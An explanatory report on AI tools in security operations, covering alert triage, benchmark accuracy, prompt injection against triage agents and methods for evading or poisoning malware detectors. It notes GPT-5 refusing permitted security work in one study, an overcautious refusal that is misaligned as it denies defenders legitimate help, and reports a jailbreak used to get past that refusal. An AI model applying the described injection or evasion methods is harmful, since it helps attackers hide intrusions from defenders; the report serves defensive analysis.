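# Security risks of AI tools used in organisations' cyber defence

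## Security operations and the AI tools used in them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. It works from alerts, which are automatic warnings of suspicious activity on a computer, account or network. Many SOCs receive far more alerts than their staff can examine. Security teams have long used machine learning to score files and events. They now also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to explain alerts, pick out the important ones and, in some cases, act on the machines concerned. This saves staff a lot of reading, but it also gives attackers a new target. An attacker who manipulates a tool that filters alerts can use it to hide an intrusion. The tool can also do damage through its own mistakes.

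*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes between securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. An AI tool in a security operations centre (SOC) falls under the first two, because it is used for defence and must itself be secured.

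A hypothetical firm's systems raise 10,000 alerts a day, of which 50 come from real attacks. The firm has bought an AI tool that labels each alert as malicious or harmless and, depending on its setup, may also close alerts or isolate machines from the network. This volume of alerts is high but not unusual. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day, and *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on a triage system that uses several cooperating language models, reports tens of thousands for many security operations centres (SOCs). The share of alerts that come from real attacks, one in 200, is an assumption, because *CORTEX* describes it only as "a small fraction".

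### The path of an alert

Suppose an employee at the firm opens an email attachment. The document starts a command-line program, which contacts a server that no machine at the firm has contacted before. The mail server logs the message, the laptop logs the new program and the firewall logs the connection. Security staff call these records telemetry. Devices, applications, operating systems and cloud services can all produce telemetry (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025), and the records stay scattered across the network until something gathers them.

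The SIEM (security information and event management system) collects logs and raises alerts. Different products use different names for the same field, so the SIEM first converts them to a common format. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) cites "src_ip" in one log and "sourceAddress" in another. The SIEM then compares the records with a baseline of normal activity and a set of rules. In the example, a rule that looks for documents starting command-line programs finds a match and triggers an alert. The SIEM can only check the records it receives. If an organisation forwards logs from only 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers (the machines that check staff logins), the SIEM misses the logs from the other two, and so does any AI tool that works from the SIEM.

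Another alert may come from the laptop itself. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each machine, detects attacks and can respond to them, for instance by cutting the machine off from the network. Crowley (2026) surveyed SOC staff for *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* and found that the three most common triggers for a response were endpoint security alerts (86% of respondents), automated SIEM alerts (78%) and reports from users (77%).

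The next step is triage, in which the team decides which alerts are real, which matter most and which it can close. A first-tier analyst either closes an alert or escalates it to more experienced colleagues. Most alerts are harmless, but many of these are not errors. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. If the firm's own IT department sends out documents with scripts in them, the rule in the example will fire on those too, and telling the difference takes local knowledge. Benign triggers may also explain an apparent conflict in the published numbers. *CORTEX* cites industry reports in which only 40 to 45% of alerts are false positives, but a good part of the remainder are presumably benign triggers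 rather than attacks.

An unnecessary escalation in triage wastes an analyst's time, but a wrongly closed alert can let an attack continue because, as Tsegai and colleagues note, it may receive no further review. Analysts cannot review every alert. At five minutes each, the example firm's 10,000 daily alerts would take about 830 hours a day, or more than a hundred analysts on eight-hour shifts. Fuchs reports that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Vendors offer AI tools to handle the alerts that analysts cannot get to, but accuracy alone is a poor measure of these tools, since one that closed all 10,000 alerts would be right 99.5% of the time and miss every attack.

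An analyst investigates an escalated alert by searching the telemetry around it. The analyst may check whether the same attachment reached other people, what the program did after it connected, and whether the employee's account has logged in from anywhere new. This information is spread across different machines and times, and the analyst finds it by querying the SIEM.

If the attack is real, the team moves to containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading. Here, the team could isolate the laptop, disable the employee's account or block the server. Software could do this before language models arrived. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms run "playbooks", predefined steps for a given kind of event, and can automatically quarantine a system, block traffic or revoke a login. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured platform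 may mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and disrupt the organisation's own services, so this danger predates the current tools. However, people write a playbook's steps in advance, so a colleague can read them before they run.

### Detectors, assistants and agents

A detector is a machine-learning model that scores or labels files, events or behaviour as malicious or harmless. It sits early on the path, inside the EDR or beside the SIEM's rules. Some detectors learn the usual sequence of events in a log and flag departures from it. Others, such as the research system NoDoze, score an alert against the history of how activities on the network depend on one another. A detector needs only read access to its input, but the firm may set the EDR to block anything that scores above a threshold. Attackers target detectors through evasion, changing an input so that the detector misclassifies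 it, and through poisoning, corrupting the data from which a model learns or retrieves information. Tsegai and colleagues stress that designers fix a detector's procedure beforehand, so a detector with too little evidence cannot look for more.

Assistants and agents run on a large language model, a program that predicts the text that follows its input, one fragment (a "token") at a time. The developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the contents of a log all reach the model as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database, where engineers can guarantee that the system never runs stored data as a command. A language model has no internal division between data and instructions. Developers can mark which part is data and train the model to prioritise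 the real instructions, but this only makes the model less likely to confuse the two.

Prompt injection means placing text in material that a language model will read, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. The attacker does not need access to the AI system, only a way to add text to that material. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it. Two rates measure how well these attacks work on a defensive tool. The injection success rate is the share of attempts in which the injected text changes the output as the attacker intended. The suppression rate is the share of malicious records that an attack causes the tool to label harmless. If an attack did this to 20 of the example firm's 50 real alerts, the suppression rate would be 40%.

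An assistant is a language model that labels, summarises or advises but cannot act on systems. Given the alert about the attachment, the related logs and a question from the analyst, it might return a paragraph on what the program did, a suggested label and a draft query. Its input is whatever the analyst pastes in and whatever the product lets it read. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) lists typical uses, including drafting updates for executives and combining alerts, logs and forensic traces into one coherent explanation of an incident. An assistant can be badly wrong, but a person has to read its answer and act on it before any system changes.

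An agent is a language model that can call tools, run queries or commands and choose its next step. The tools are ordinary programs, and software around the model gives it a list of them. The model writes a request to use one, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Without tools, the model could only produce text. An agent investigating the alert about the attachment might search for other recipients, then check the server's address, then reach a verdict and order the laptop to be isolated. Its input is therefore the alert plus everything its searches return, and its output includes changes to real systems. The trade press article *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* (Patel, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as a model connected to the SIEM, the EDR and the ticketing system through one or more service accounts,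 which are software logins with real permissions.

Microsoft documents one such product, its Security Alert Triage Agent, which starts automatically when a relevant alert appears. It is generally available for emails that staff report as suspicious, while Microsoft lists its handling of cloud and identity alerts as a preview. The agent marks alerts it judges to be false positives as such and closes them. If it judges an alert to be malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. It attaches an explanation in both cases. For email work, it needs read access to security data and message content, and the right to manage alerts. These permissions would not let it isolate a machine, so the example firm's tool, with isolation switched on, has considerably more access. Analysts can correct the agent's verdicts on emails in plain language, and if they choose to save a correction as a lesson,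 the agent stores it and uses it in later decisions. Microsoft advises customers to follow least privilege, which means giving a tool only the access its task needs.

### What sets defensive tools apart

Prompt injection is a problem for all business software that contains a language model. A model that summarises meeting notes rarely processes hostile text, but a triage tool does so every day because attackers write much of its input: the emails they send, the names of files they leave behind, the commands they run and the web requests recorded in server logs. Microsoft's agent processes messages that somebody has already reported as suspicious. Such text enters the tool at a trust boundary, where data or commands pass between parts of a system that the organisation trusts to different degrees.

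Defensive tools also hold high privileges. To investigate, they have to read data from across the organisation, often including mail and login records, and to contain an attack they need the power to cut off machines and accounts. Six national agencies from five countries state in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. David C takes a similar view, arguing that once a model can call tools, its designers should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

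The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that would rule out much of what an agent does in a SOC, and certainly the isolation of machines. The advice is somewhat at odds with the Australian Cyber Security Centre's other guide, published in the same month, which lists running several response playbooks at once, at machine speed, as a possible use of AI, with people overseeing the high-impact decisions.

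AI tools also affect the analysts, who see the firm's systems largely through them. If a tool closes an alert, analysts may never look at that alert again, and if it summarises one, they may well work from the summary. An attack that the tool has labelled harmless produces no visible fault, and the slightly shorter queue looks the same as on a quiet day. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes such errors harder to catch. Crowley rates an analyst who trusts the tool as a bigger risk than a bad tool.

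Other software has some of these features. Spam filters read hostile text, and backup systems hold high privileges. A SOC agent is unusual because it combines them. It can read text written by an attacker, it can isolate machines, and it writes the account of events for the people who might otherwise have noticed something wrong.

### How many SOCs use them

Crowley's survey, published by the training organisation SANS Institute in June 2026, has the most useful recent figures. It drew on 444 people who work in monitoring or security operations, and its sponsors included the security company Horizon3.ai and Dataminr. Of the respondents, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% work in a SOC where those tools are part of a defined workflow. The other 43% use them without one. The most common approach, at 38%, is to use a vendor's product without customising it. SANS (2026) gives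 the headline figure on its summary page as "79% of SOCs", but the survey counted people, several of whom may share an employer. The survey also grouped AI and machine learning together, so an old malware classifier counts the same as a new agent.

For *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, Darktrace, which sells AI security products, worked with AimPoint Group to survey 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries in October and November 2025. Of the respondents, 77% reported generative AI or language models in their security tools and 67% reported agents, though Darktrace suspects that some misidentified what they have. When asked about AI in their security operations centre, 14% said it can take some actions independently, 70% said it can act with human approval and 13% said it only makes recommendations.

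Those answers vary a lot with respondents' jobs. Among chief information security officers, 18% reported independent action and 5% reported recommendations only; among threat analysts, the figures were 9% and 27%. The analysts work more closely with the tools, so their answers are probably more accurate. But the sample leans heavily towards managers, and only 8% of Darktrace's participants were operators, analysts or incident responders.

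Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, another vendor survey, found that 40% of respondents had deployed AI in the SOC, 56% were evaluating or piloting it and 4% had no plans to use it. The 40% is about half of Crowley's 79% but close to his 36%, which suggests that respondents who say "deployed" mean official use. An analyst with a chatbot open in another window would count towards Crowley's 79% but perhaps not towards Prophet's 40%. If the example firm let its tool isolate machines without human approval, it would belong to Darktrace's 14%. That figure is a year old and may well have risen.

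## How AI changes triage and detection

### How a tool triages an alert

The alert about the employee's attachment contains little more than the name of a rule, a machine, a user and a time. Without an AI tool, an analyst who wants to find out whether the attachment was dangerous looks up the laptop's owner in one system, the email in another and the server's address in a third, then pastes the results into a ticket. Ankit Gupta of the car-loan company Exeter Finance and Shilpi Mittal of the food company Tyson Foods described this work at the RSAC security conference in 2026. According to American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026), analysts had to search for context across five to seven tools.

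An agent can run these searches itself. Tsegai and colleagues built a test environment called ALERT-BENCH, in which an agent receives one alert and can use a SIEM to do five things: list other alerts from the same rule or machine, search the logs for a user name or internet address, count alerts over a period, look for spikes and rare combinations, and look up which machine an identifier belongs to. For the example firm's alert, an agent might search for the unknown server's address, find that two other laptops contacted it that morning, and then list recent alerts on those laptops. When the agent stops searching or reaches its limit, it gives a label and its reasons, and the alert is either closed or escalated.

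Some tools grade alerts instead of sorting them into two groups. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rates each alert low, medium, high or critical. The system converts the logs to a common format, and a cloud model sorts the alert by type of threat. A specialised model on the organisation's own premises then grades the alert and gives three to five short reasons. The reasons are short because a security operations centre typically has one to five minutes per alert and long explanations slow the model down, but an analyst cannot check the grade without them.

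Weighing the evidence is harder than collecting it. In one of Tsegai and colleagues' examples, a mail server logged seven successful logins by one user within three minutes. The model first labelled this an attack because the logins were too close together for someone typing a password. A separate copy of the model, given the evidence but not the first copy's reasoning, produced the counterargument that all seven came from one internal address with no failed attempts, as happens when a mail program reconnects. A third copy, given both arguments to compare, correctly closed the alert.

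This three-part system took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert. The example firm could triage its 10,000 daily alerts for about $1,100, work that would take analysts 830 hours. Analysts would then spend most of their time on the alerts that the system escalates. They would still have to supply facts that the logs may not contain, such as whether the IT department had planned maintenance that night.

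How much work is left to people depends on the product. At Exeter and Tyson, the AI could only read data by default, and an analyst had to approve any response. Microsoft's triage agent closes some alerts on its own.

AI can also help before triage, by writing the rules that raise alerts. *CTI-REALM*, a Microsoft benchmark, gives an agent reports on attackers' methods and tests whether it can write rules that detect emulated attacks on Linux machines and cloud systems. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of 16 models, at 0.637, which includes credit for good decisions along the way. A poorly written rule can run without an error message and still miss the attack or add more false alarms.

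### Why an accurate tool raises mostly false alarms

Sensitivity, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of real attack alerts that a tool flags. Specificity is the share of harmless alerts that the tool labels harmless, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks. Precision depends on how common attacks are, so a vendor that measures it at one customer cannot promise the same figure to another.

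Suppose the example firm's tool has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. Of the 50 real alerts each day, it flags 47.5 on average and misses 2.5. Of the 9,950 harmless alerts, it wrongly flags 2%, or 199. The analysts therefore receive about 247 flagged alerts a day, of which about 19% are real (the tool's precision).

So four out of five flagged alerts are false alarms, even though the tool is right about 98% of all alerts. This happens because the firm has 199 harmless alerts for every real one, and 2% of a very large group can easily outnumber 95% of a small one. If *p* is the share of alerts that are real, then:

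precision = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The share of alerts that are true attacks may be even lower than the one in 200 the firm assumed. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) cites a study of a real SOC in which true attacks made up only 0.01% of network alerts. The table shows how the same tool would perform on 10,000 alerts at different shares of true attacks.

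| Share of alerts that are real | Real alerts flagged | Harmless alerts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 0.5% (the example firm) | 47.5 | 199 | 19% |
| 0.01% | 0.95 | 200 | 0.5% |

Better sensitivity would barely reduce the share of alerts that are false alarms. If the firm's tool detected every attack, its precision would only rise from 19% to 20%. To reach 50% precision, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

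A precision of 19% can still be very useful. Three analysts can check 247 alerts in a day, since at five minutes each the work takes about 20 hours. The greater worry is that the tool closes 2.5 real alerts each day, or about 900 a year. An intrusion often sets off several alerts, so missing one does not always mean missing the attack, but a tool that misclassifies one alert may well misclassify similar ones from the same intrusion.

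A tool that flags more alerts will usually catch more attacks and raise more false alarms. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) includes a test of several models on SIEM data. One, Qwen3-Next-80B, had a sensitivity of 95.8% but wrongly flagged 77.6% of harmless cases, which at the example firm would mean about 7,700 false alarms a day. A majority vote among three other models cut the false-positive rate to 12%, but sensitivity fell to 70.8%. The firm would then have about 1,200 false alarms a day and miss 15 of its 50 real alerts.

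### How accurately models label alerts

The published results range from nearly perfect to very poor. Some of the best are in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), a study by Concordia University and Defence Research and Development Canada with Canadian government funding. GPT-5 correctly labelled 98 of 100 alerts in one set and 34 of 35 in another. It raised no false alarms on the 80 harmless alerts in the two sets.

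These sets are small, and half of the alerts in the larger one were real. Zero errors in 80 is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 3.7%, which would give the example firm more than 350 false alarms a day. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged seven of the 80, a rate that would give the firm about 870 false alarms a day.

In the wider study, GPT-5 also treated some of the security work as a policy violation, so Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, to make it finish. A company might not want to rely on jailbreaks in its security operations centre (SOC).

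False alarms were a serious problem for some of the models tested in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, a 2026 paper by Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues from the University of Chicago, Google and the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers prepared 51 scenarios from operating system logs. They recorded 25 themselves and took 26 from OpTC, a public dataset from the US defence research agency DARPA. In the OpTC triage test, all five models caught all five attacks, but the false-positive rate was 8% for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, 17% for Llama 4 Maverick, 79% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

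These rates are per chunk of a log, not per alert, so they cannot be used directly in the example firm's calculation. If checking an alert meant reading several chunks, the model would have several chances to raise a false alarm. The models' explanations suggest that they were often misled by unusual file or program names and bursts of activity, both of which are common on ordinary office computers.

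Tsegai and colleagues, from Virginia Tech, Google and North Carolina State University, found the opposite error. They replayed a simulated four-day attack and had agents triage 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 were real. The agents all used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, but followed five common designs for organising their work. Depending on the design, they missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the real alerts. The simplest design, which made up to three searches and then answered, did best.

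The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. One design, which reasons after each search and then chooses the next, closed 98.6% of real alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. But a search can come back empty because the model searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Having the model check its own work did not help. In one design, the check corrected 25 wrong labels but made 132 correct ones wrong.

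The three-part system from the mail server example, called AIDA, did far better with the same model. It requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate one. It missed 3.1% of the real alerts and wrongly flagged 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. The software around a model can evidently matter as much as the model itself. AIDA's precision was 94.8% in this test, where 18% of the alerts were real. At the example firm, where a much smaller share of alerts is real, the same error rates would give a precision of about 29%.

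Most of the real alerts in the test, 220 of 225, came from two kinds of website scan, which are noisy and repetitive. AIDA missed all three alerts from a different kind of scan and one of the two from an attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine. Five alerts are too few to support a conclusion, but a SOC would particularly want to catch an attacker who is gaining privileges. In a second simulated attack from the same family of datasets, AIDA missed one of 20 real alerts. Its designers have not yet tested it on logs that another organisation collected independently.

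### Investigation and threat hunting

After triage, someone has to work out what the attacker did. Jajodia and colleagues tested AI on this task with 25 incidents and 229 questions. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered about 82% of the questions about an incident, but it got every question right in only eight of the 25 incidents. One early mistake often led to several wrong answers later. For example, a model that failed to extract a malicious file from network traffic could not answer questions about the file.

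*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents investigate cyberattacks by querying a database of logs. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and collected 57 tables of logs from Microsoft products. A correct answer scores 1, and an agent gets partial credit for finding a step on the way to it. On 589 test questions, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.606 and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.582, about twice the older GPT-4o's 0.293. However, each question gives the agent a known alert to start from, so it doesn't have to work out whether there is anything to find.

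In threat hunting, analysts have no alert to start from and search for attacks that may not have raised one. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested five models on databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, asking for the exact times of malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of these events on average. No model met the paper's minimum for unsupervised use, which was to find at least half of the events in every category of attacker tactic.

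That test dates from April 2026, and newer models are probably better at hunting. The most recent results are from a benchmark published in September 2026 by Wang and colleagues at China's Zhongguancun Laboratory, who reconstructed attacks from published reports and hid them among normal activity. The agent received three leads, two of them false, and had to write a report that cited log records as evidence. With complete logs, GPT-6 Astra found enough evidence for 80.3% of the attacker actions that the logs could prove, compared with 16.4% from simply looking up the leads.

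The average for all 11 models, including tests with incomplete logs, was lower, at 44.3%. Their reports cited enough evidence for only 25.0% of the provable actions, because the agents often found the right records and then failed to cite them. An analyst who reads only the report may therefore know less about the attack than the agent's searches revealed.

Some benchmarks test analysis without any searching. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a project by Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, used multiple-choice questions. The models answered 23 to 34% correctly on malware analysis and 43 to 53% on threat intelligence reports. These scores are better than they look, since a question can have several right options and a model must select all of them and no others. They also describe models from 2025. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a paper on detecting insider threats, criticises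 multiple choice because the model doesn't have to extract evidence from raw telemetry, which is a large part of an analyst's job.

### From benchmarks to live alerts

A SOC choosing a tool needs to know whether a good benchmark score means good performance on its own alerts. The benchmark studies described here used recorded, simulated or reconstructed attacks, and none reports testing the same model in a working SOC to compare results. They contain some indirect evidence, most of which suggests that scores are a weak guide to performance in a working SOC.

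Wang and colleagues tested the same attacks with different sets of logs. When they removed the network logs and kept only those from individual machines, the share of provable actions supported by the models' reports fell only slightly, from 27.5% to 25.9%. But the reports no longer supported 35.5% of the actions they had covered before, even though the remaining logs still contained enough evidence. Newly covered actions made up for most of the loss. In one case, the agent queried a web log that was no longer available and never found the remaining record that would have proved the action. Every organisation collects a different set of logs, so a tool could get the same overall score at two SOCs but miss different parts of an attack at each.

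The ranking of models is also unstable. In Anand and colleagues' triage test, on a condensed version of logs the researchers recorded themselves, Llama 4 Maverick made no mistakes, while GPT-5 raised three false alarms. On the raw version of some of those logs, each model missed one of three attacks and raised no false alarms. On the OpTC logs, GPT-5 raised half as many false alarms as Llama. Changing the prompt could help one model and harm another. Anand and colleagues therefore advise against using benchmarks to rank models without carefully testing different set-ups.

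Jajodia and colleagues tested GPT-5 on what they call live tasks, and it answered 17 of 20 questions correctly. These tasks were exercises from security training websites, published after the model's training data ended, so the model is less likely to have memorised the answers. However, a training exercise comes with evidence files and a known solution, and a real alert often has neither. Microsoft has announced plans for benchmarks based on the threats in each customer's own systems, which would be a much closer test of real alert handling.

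Gupta and Mittal reported that in working SOCs, their AI assistant cut the average time to detect a threat by 36% and the average time to respond by 22%, and that false positives fell by 16 percentage points. They attributed the gains to summaries and evidence gathering. When they let the AI make decisions or act on alerts, it created new incidents.

These numbers are encouraging but hard to interpret. The presenters had built the assistant, and American Banker's account includes no sample size or comparison group, so other changes at the companies might explain part of the improvement. The faster detection is also a little puzzling, because an assistant that summarises alerts can be used only after an alert has been raised. Perhaps the companies measured the time until an analyst recognised the threat.

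A 2024 laboratory study by Oniagbi, which Deason and colleagues cite, also found that language model assistance made first-tier triage significantly faster and reduced the mental load on analysts. The assistance worked better as an aid to a person than as an independent agent. The study used an artificial SOC, where a missed attack had no real consequences. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that AI speeds up gathering and summarising information, but much weaker evidence that it can safely close alerts by itself.

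### Alerts from the firm's own use of AI

Live alerts also change faster than benchmarks. The OpTC logs date from 2019, before developers had coding agents on their laptops. A coding agent may open a command line, read stored passwords, download software and create a network tunnel as part of its normal work. An intruder does much the same in the early stages of an attack, so both trigger the same detection rules. Other staff also cause alerts when they connect AI services to their work accounts.

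The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) describes one security provider's review of about 16.9 million alerts from many organisations. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, came from the organisations' own use of AI. At that rate, the example firm would get 43 such alerts a day. But the monthly number of these alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, so a SOC that planned its staffing around the average would soon fall behind.

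The provider classed 94.1% of these 73,000 alerts as noise, 5.8% as genuine security risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. If the example firm's tool had to find those 15 with its usual sensitivity and specificity, its precision would be about 1%.

A tool that closed all alerts of this kind would also close the 5.8%, or roughly 4,200, that revealed real weaknesses, such as a coding agent running with its permission safeguards turned off. It would also help an intruder whose activity looked like a coding agent's.

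## Attacks on machine-learning detectors: evasion and poisoning

An intruder's activity may resemble a coding agent's by chance, but attackers can also create such a resemblance deliberately, through evasion, or teach a detector to overlook them, through poisoning. Both attacks are older than today's language models and work even on detectors that cannot read instructions. They also take effect before triage. If the detector on the employee's laptop scores the attachment as harmless, it raises no alert, and the triage tool has nothing to examine.

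### A score and a threshold

A detector converts a file into a list of numbers called features, such as which system functions the program calls or how often each byte value occurs. It uses these to calculate a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags the file if the score reaches a threshold. If the example firm's detector has a threshold of 0.6, it flags a program that scores 0.9 but not one that scores 0.55. Engineers can score a large set of harmless files and set the threshold to give an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 1%. A firm that wants fewer false alarms has to raise the threshold, but attackers then don't need to lower their malware's score as much to avoid detection.

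Evasion is a search for a changed file that falls below the threshold and still does its job. *PhantomCall* (2026), which describes an attack on Windows malware detectors, puts this formally. Given a malicious program *m*, the attacker looks for a program *m\** such that:

score(*m\**) < threshold, and *m\** behaves as *m* did

The harder part of evading a malware detector is changing the file without breaking it. An attacker can slightly alter every pixel in an image without a person noticing, but changing one byte of a program can turn an instruction into a different one and crash the program. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) explains that the altered file must still be valid, run and carry out its original purpose. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) points out that a file may be valid but fail to run, or run but no longer do anything malicious. Attackers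 therefore often add harmless material and leave the malicious part unchanged.

Researchers have not always checked that altered apps still work. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) ran altered Android apps on a real phone and compared the system functions they called with those called by the originals. Of 50 apps altered by an earlier attack, AdvDroidZero, only 28 passed this test. Correcting for broken apps lowers AdvDroidZero's success rate against Drebin, a standard research detector, from 84% to an estimated 48%. The same correction lowers the rate for Scano and colleagues' own attack much less, from 94% to 86%.

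### What the attacker can see

An attacker who knows the whole model can calculate how much each feature adds to the score and pick the change that lowers it most. Outsiders rarely have this much access, but defenders do, so it is useful to assume full access when testing. An attacker who sees only scores can still tell whether a change helped, for example if the score falls from 0.9 to 0.8. An attacker who sees only verdicts sees "malicious" at both 0.9 and 0.61, and so learns little until a file gets through.

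Such an attacker can practise on a substitute detector trained on similar data. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) built a program that learns by trial and error which pieces of harmless code to add to Android malware and when to submit the result. They allowed it 20 attempts per file against seven detectors. When the substitute had the same design and features as the target, 96.6% of the malware got through, after an average of 3.6 attempts. Across all combinations of substitute and target, 78.8% got through.

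When the researchers instead prepared the files entirely on the substitute and submitted them without using any feedback, only 43.3% evaded detection. So even verdicts alone help an attacker a lot, and anyone who can buy a copy of a security product can probably get many of them.

I would treat the 78.8% as an upper limit, because McFadden and colleagues calculated how each addition would change the features but did not run the altered apps. Some of the added code comes from an earlier attack. When Scano and colleagues tested that attack, a substantial minority of the apps it altered no longer behaved like the originals, even after they had repaired its software.

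### An experiment on Windows malware

*PhantomCall* describes an attack that adds functions to malware. These functions run but don't affect what the program does. The attacker could see the detectors' scores but not their inner workings. Detectors that pool information from all of a program's functions cannot separate the added functions from the original code, so the additions change the score. *PhantomCall* also tests whether the modified malware still works. The table shows the results with each detection threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate.

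| Detector | What it examines | Success before defence | Success after defence | Altered malware that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Raw bytes | 99.9% | 81.0% | 87% |
| MalGraph | Code within functions and calls between them | 97.1% | 82.7% | 93% |
| SAFE+GNN | Calls between functions, with a summary of each function | 85.0% | 26.3% | 97% |

The researchers used a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to run samples of the files that had evaded the undefended detectors. They compared these files' system calls with those of the originals to fill in the last column. Allowing for the broken files, roughly 82 to 90% of the malware both evaded the undefended detectors and still worked.

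The defence was a small amount of adversarial training, which means retraining a detector on examples of the attack. It used 300 altered malicious files and 300 harmless ones. Most attacks on MalConv and MalGraph still succeeded, but the attacker had to change two to three times as many places in each program and took longer to produce evasive files.

The researchers also tried simple rules that look for traces of the attack. One rule caught every altered file but also flagged 9.5% of harmless programs. Another caught 99.9% of altered files and flagged 0.1% of harmless programs, but a small variation in the attack cut its detection rate to 10.5%.

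### Adversarial training and its costs

More thorough adversarial training works better. McFadden and colleagues attacked their own detectors, added the successful files to the training data with the correct label, retrained, and repeated this for 15 rounds. An attacker with full knowledge of the hardened detectors then succeeded 9.9% of the time with the attack method used in training and 16.3% with a different one. In a related test on unhardened detectors, the full-knowledge attack succeeded 99.9% of the time. Variety in the training examples mattered a lot. Detectors hardened with a more predictable attack still let through 35.6% of files from that attack and 62.4% from the other.

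The hardened detectors were at first worse at ordinary malware detection. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale where 100 is perfect, fell from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of testing, and one detector's score fell from 78.7 to 60.8. Over three years the hardened detectors did slightly better on average than the unhardened ones, though both groups scored poorly. At a SOC, a lower F1 score means more false alarms, more missed malware or both.

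The protection is also narrow. In another test, the researchers trained the detectors against only half of the available alterations. An attacker limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one using the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time. A vendor that hardens its detector against known alterations may therefore gain very little protection against new ones.

Routine updates can also undo the hardening. When McFadden and colleagues updated hardened detectors every month with newly labelled apps, a fixed attack succeeded 19.4% of the time over three years, compared with 0.1% without the updates. Adding adversarial training to each update reduced this to 0.6%. Buyers should therefore ask vendors whether they do adversarial training and when they last repeated it.

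### Whether laboratory evasion matters in practice

Most of these experiments attack one model at a time. Commercial products usually combine models with signatures (patterns from known malware), other rules and monitoring of what programs do when they run. There is dispute over how far the laboratory results apply to these products.

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) described how adding text from a video game to malicious files made Cylance's machine-learning product score them as harmless. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, this worked on all ten of the leading malware samples for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, gave the reported success rate as about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests, and judged that attackers would need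 little effort at either rate.

BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, replied that the bypass was not universal and got past only one of the product's anti-malware components, in certain circumstances. It had fixed its cloud scoring and promised new software for customers' machines within days. Seven weeks after the disclosure, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

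Newer results give the sceptics better evidence. The *PhantomCall* researchers scanned 5,029 of their altered files with four antivirus programs. Three commercial products missed 14 to 18% of them, far below the laboratory rates, while ClamAV, which relies on signatures, missed 74%. The commercial products could still use parts of the files that the attack had not changed. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) cites an earlier attack with an even wider gap. That attack evaded one laboratory classifier 53.84% of the time, but leading antivirus engines only 2.31% of the time on average.

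However, the *PhantomCall* files had been tuned against laboratory detectors, not the products. Scano and colleagues tuned their attack against real products using VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus engines. With ten queries per app, they cut the average share of engines that detected the malware from 27% to 13%. Signing the apps with a new certificate, without changing any code, cut it to 22%. About nine engines still detected the average app after the full attack, but a typical firm runs only one engine, which may be among those that now miss the malware.

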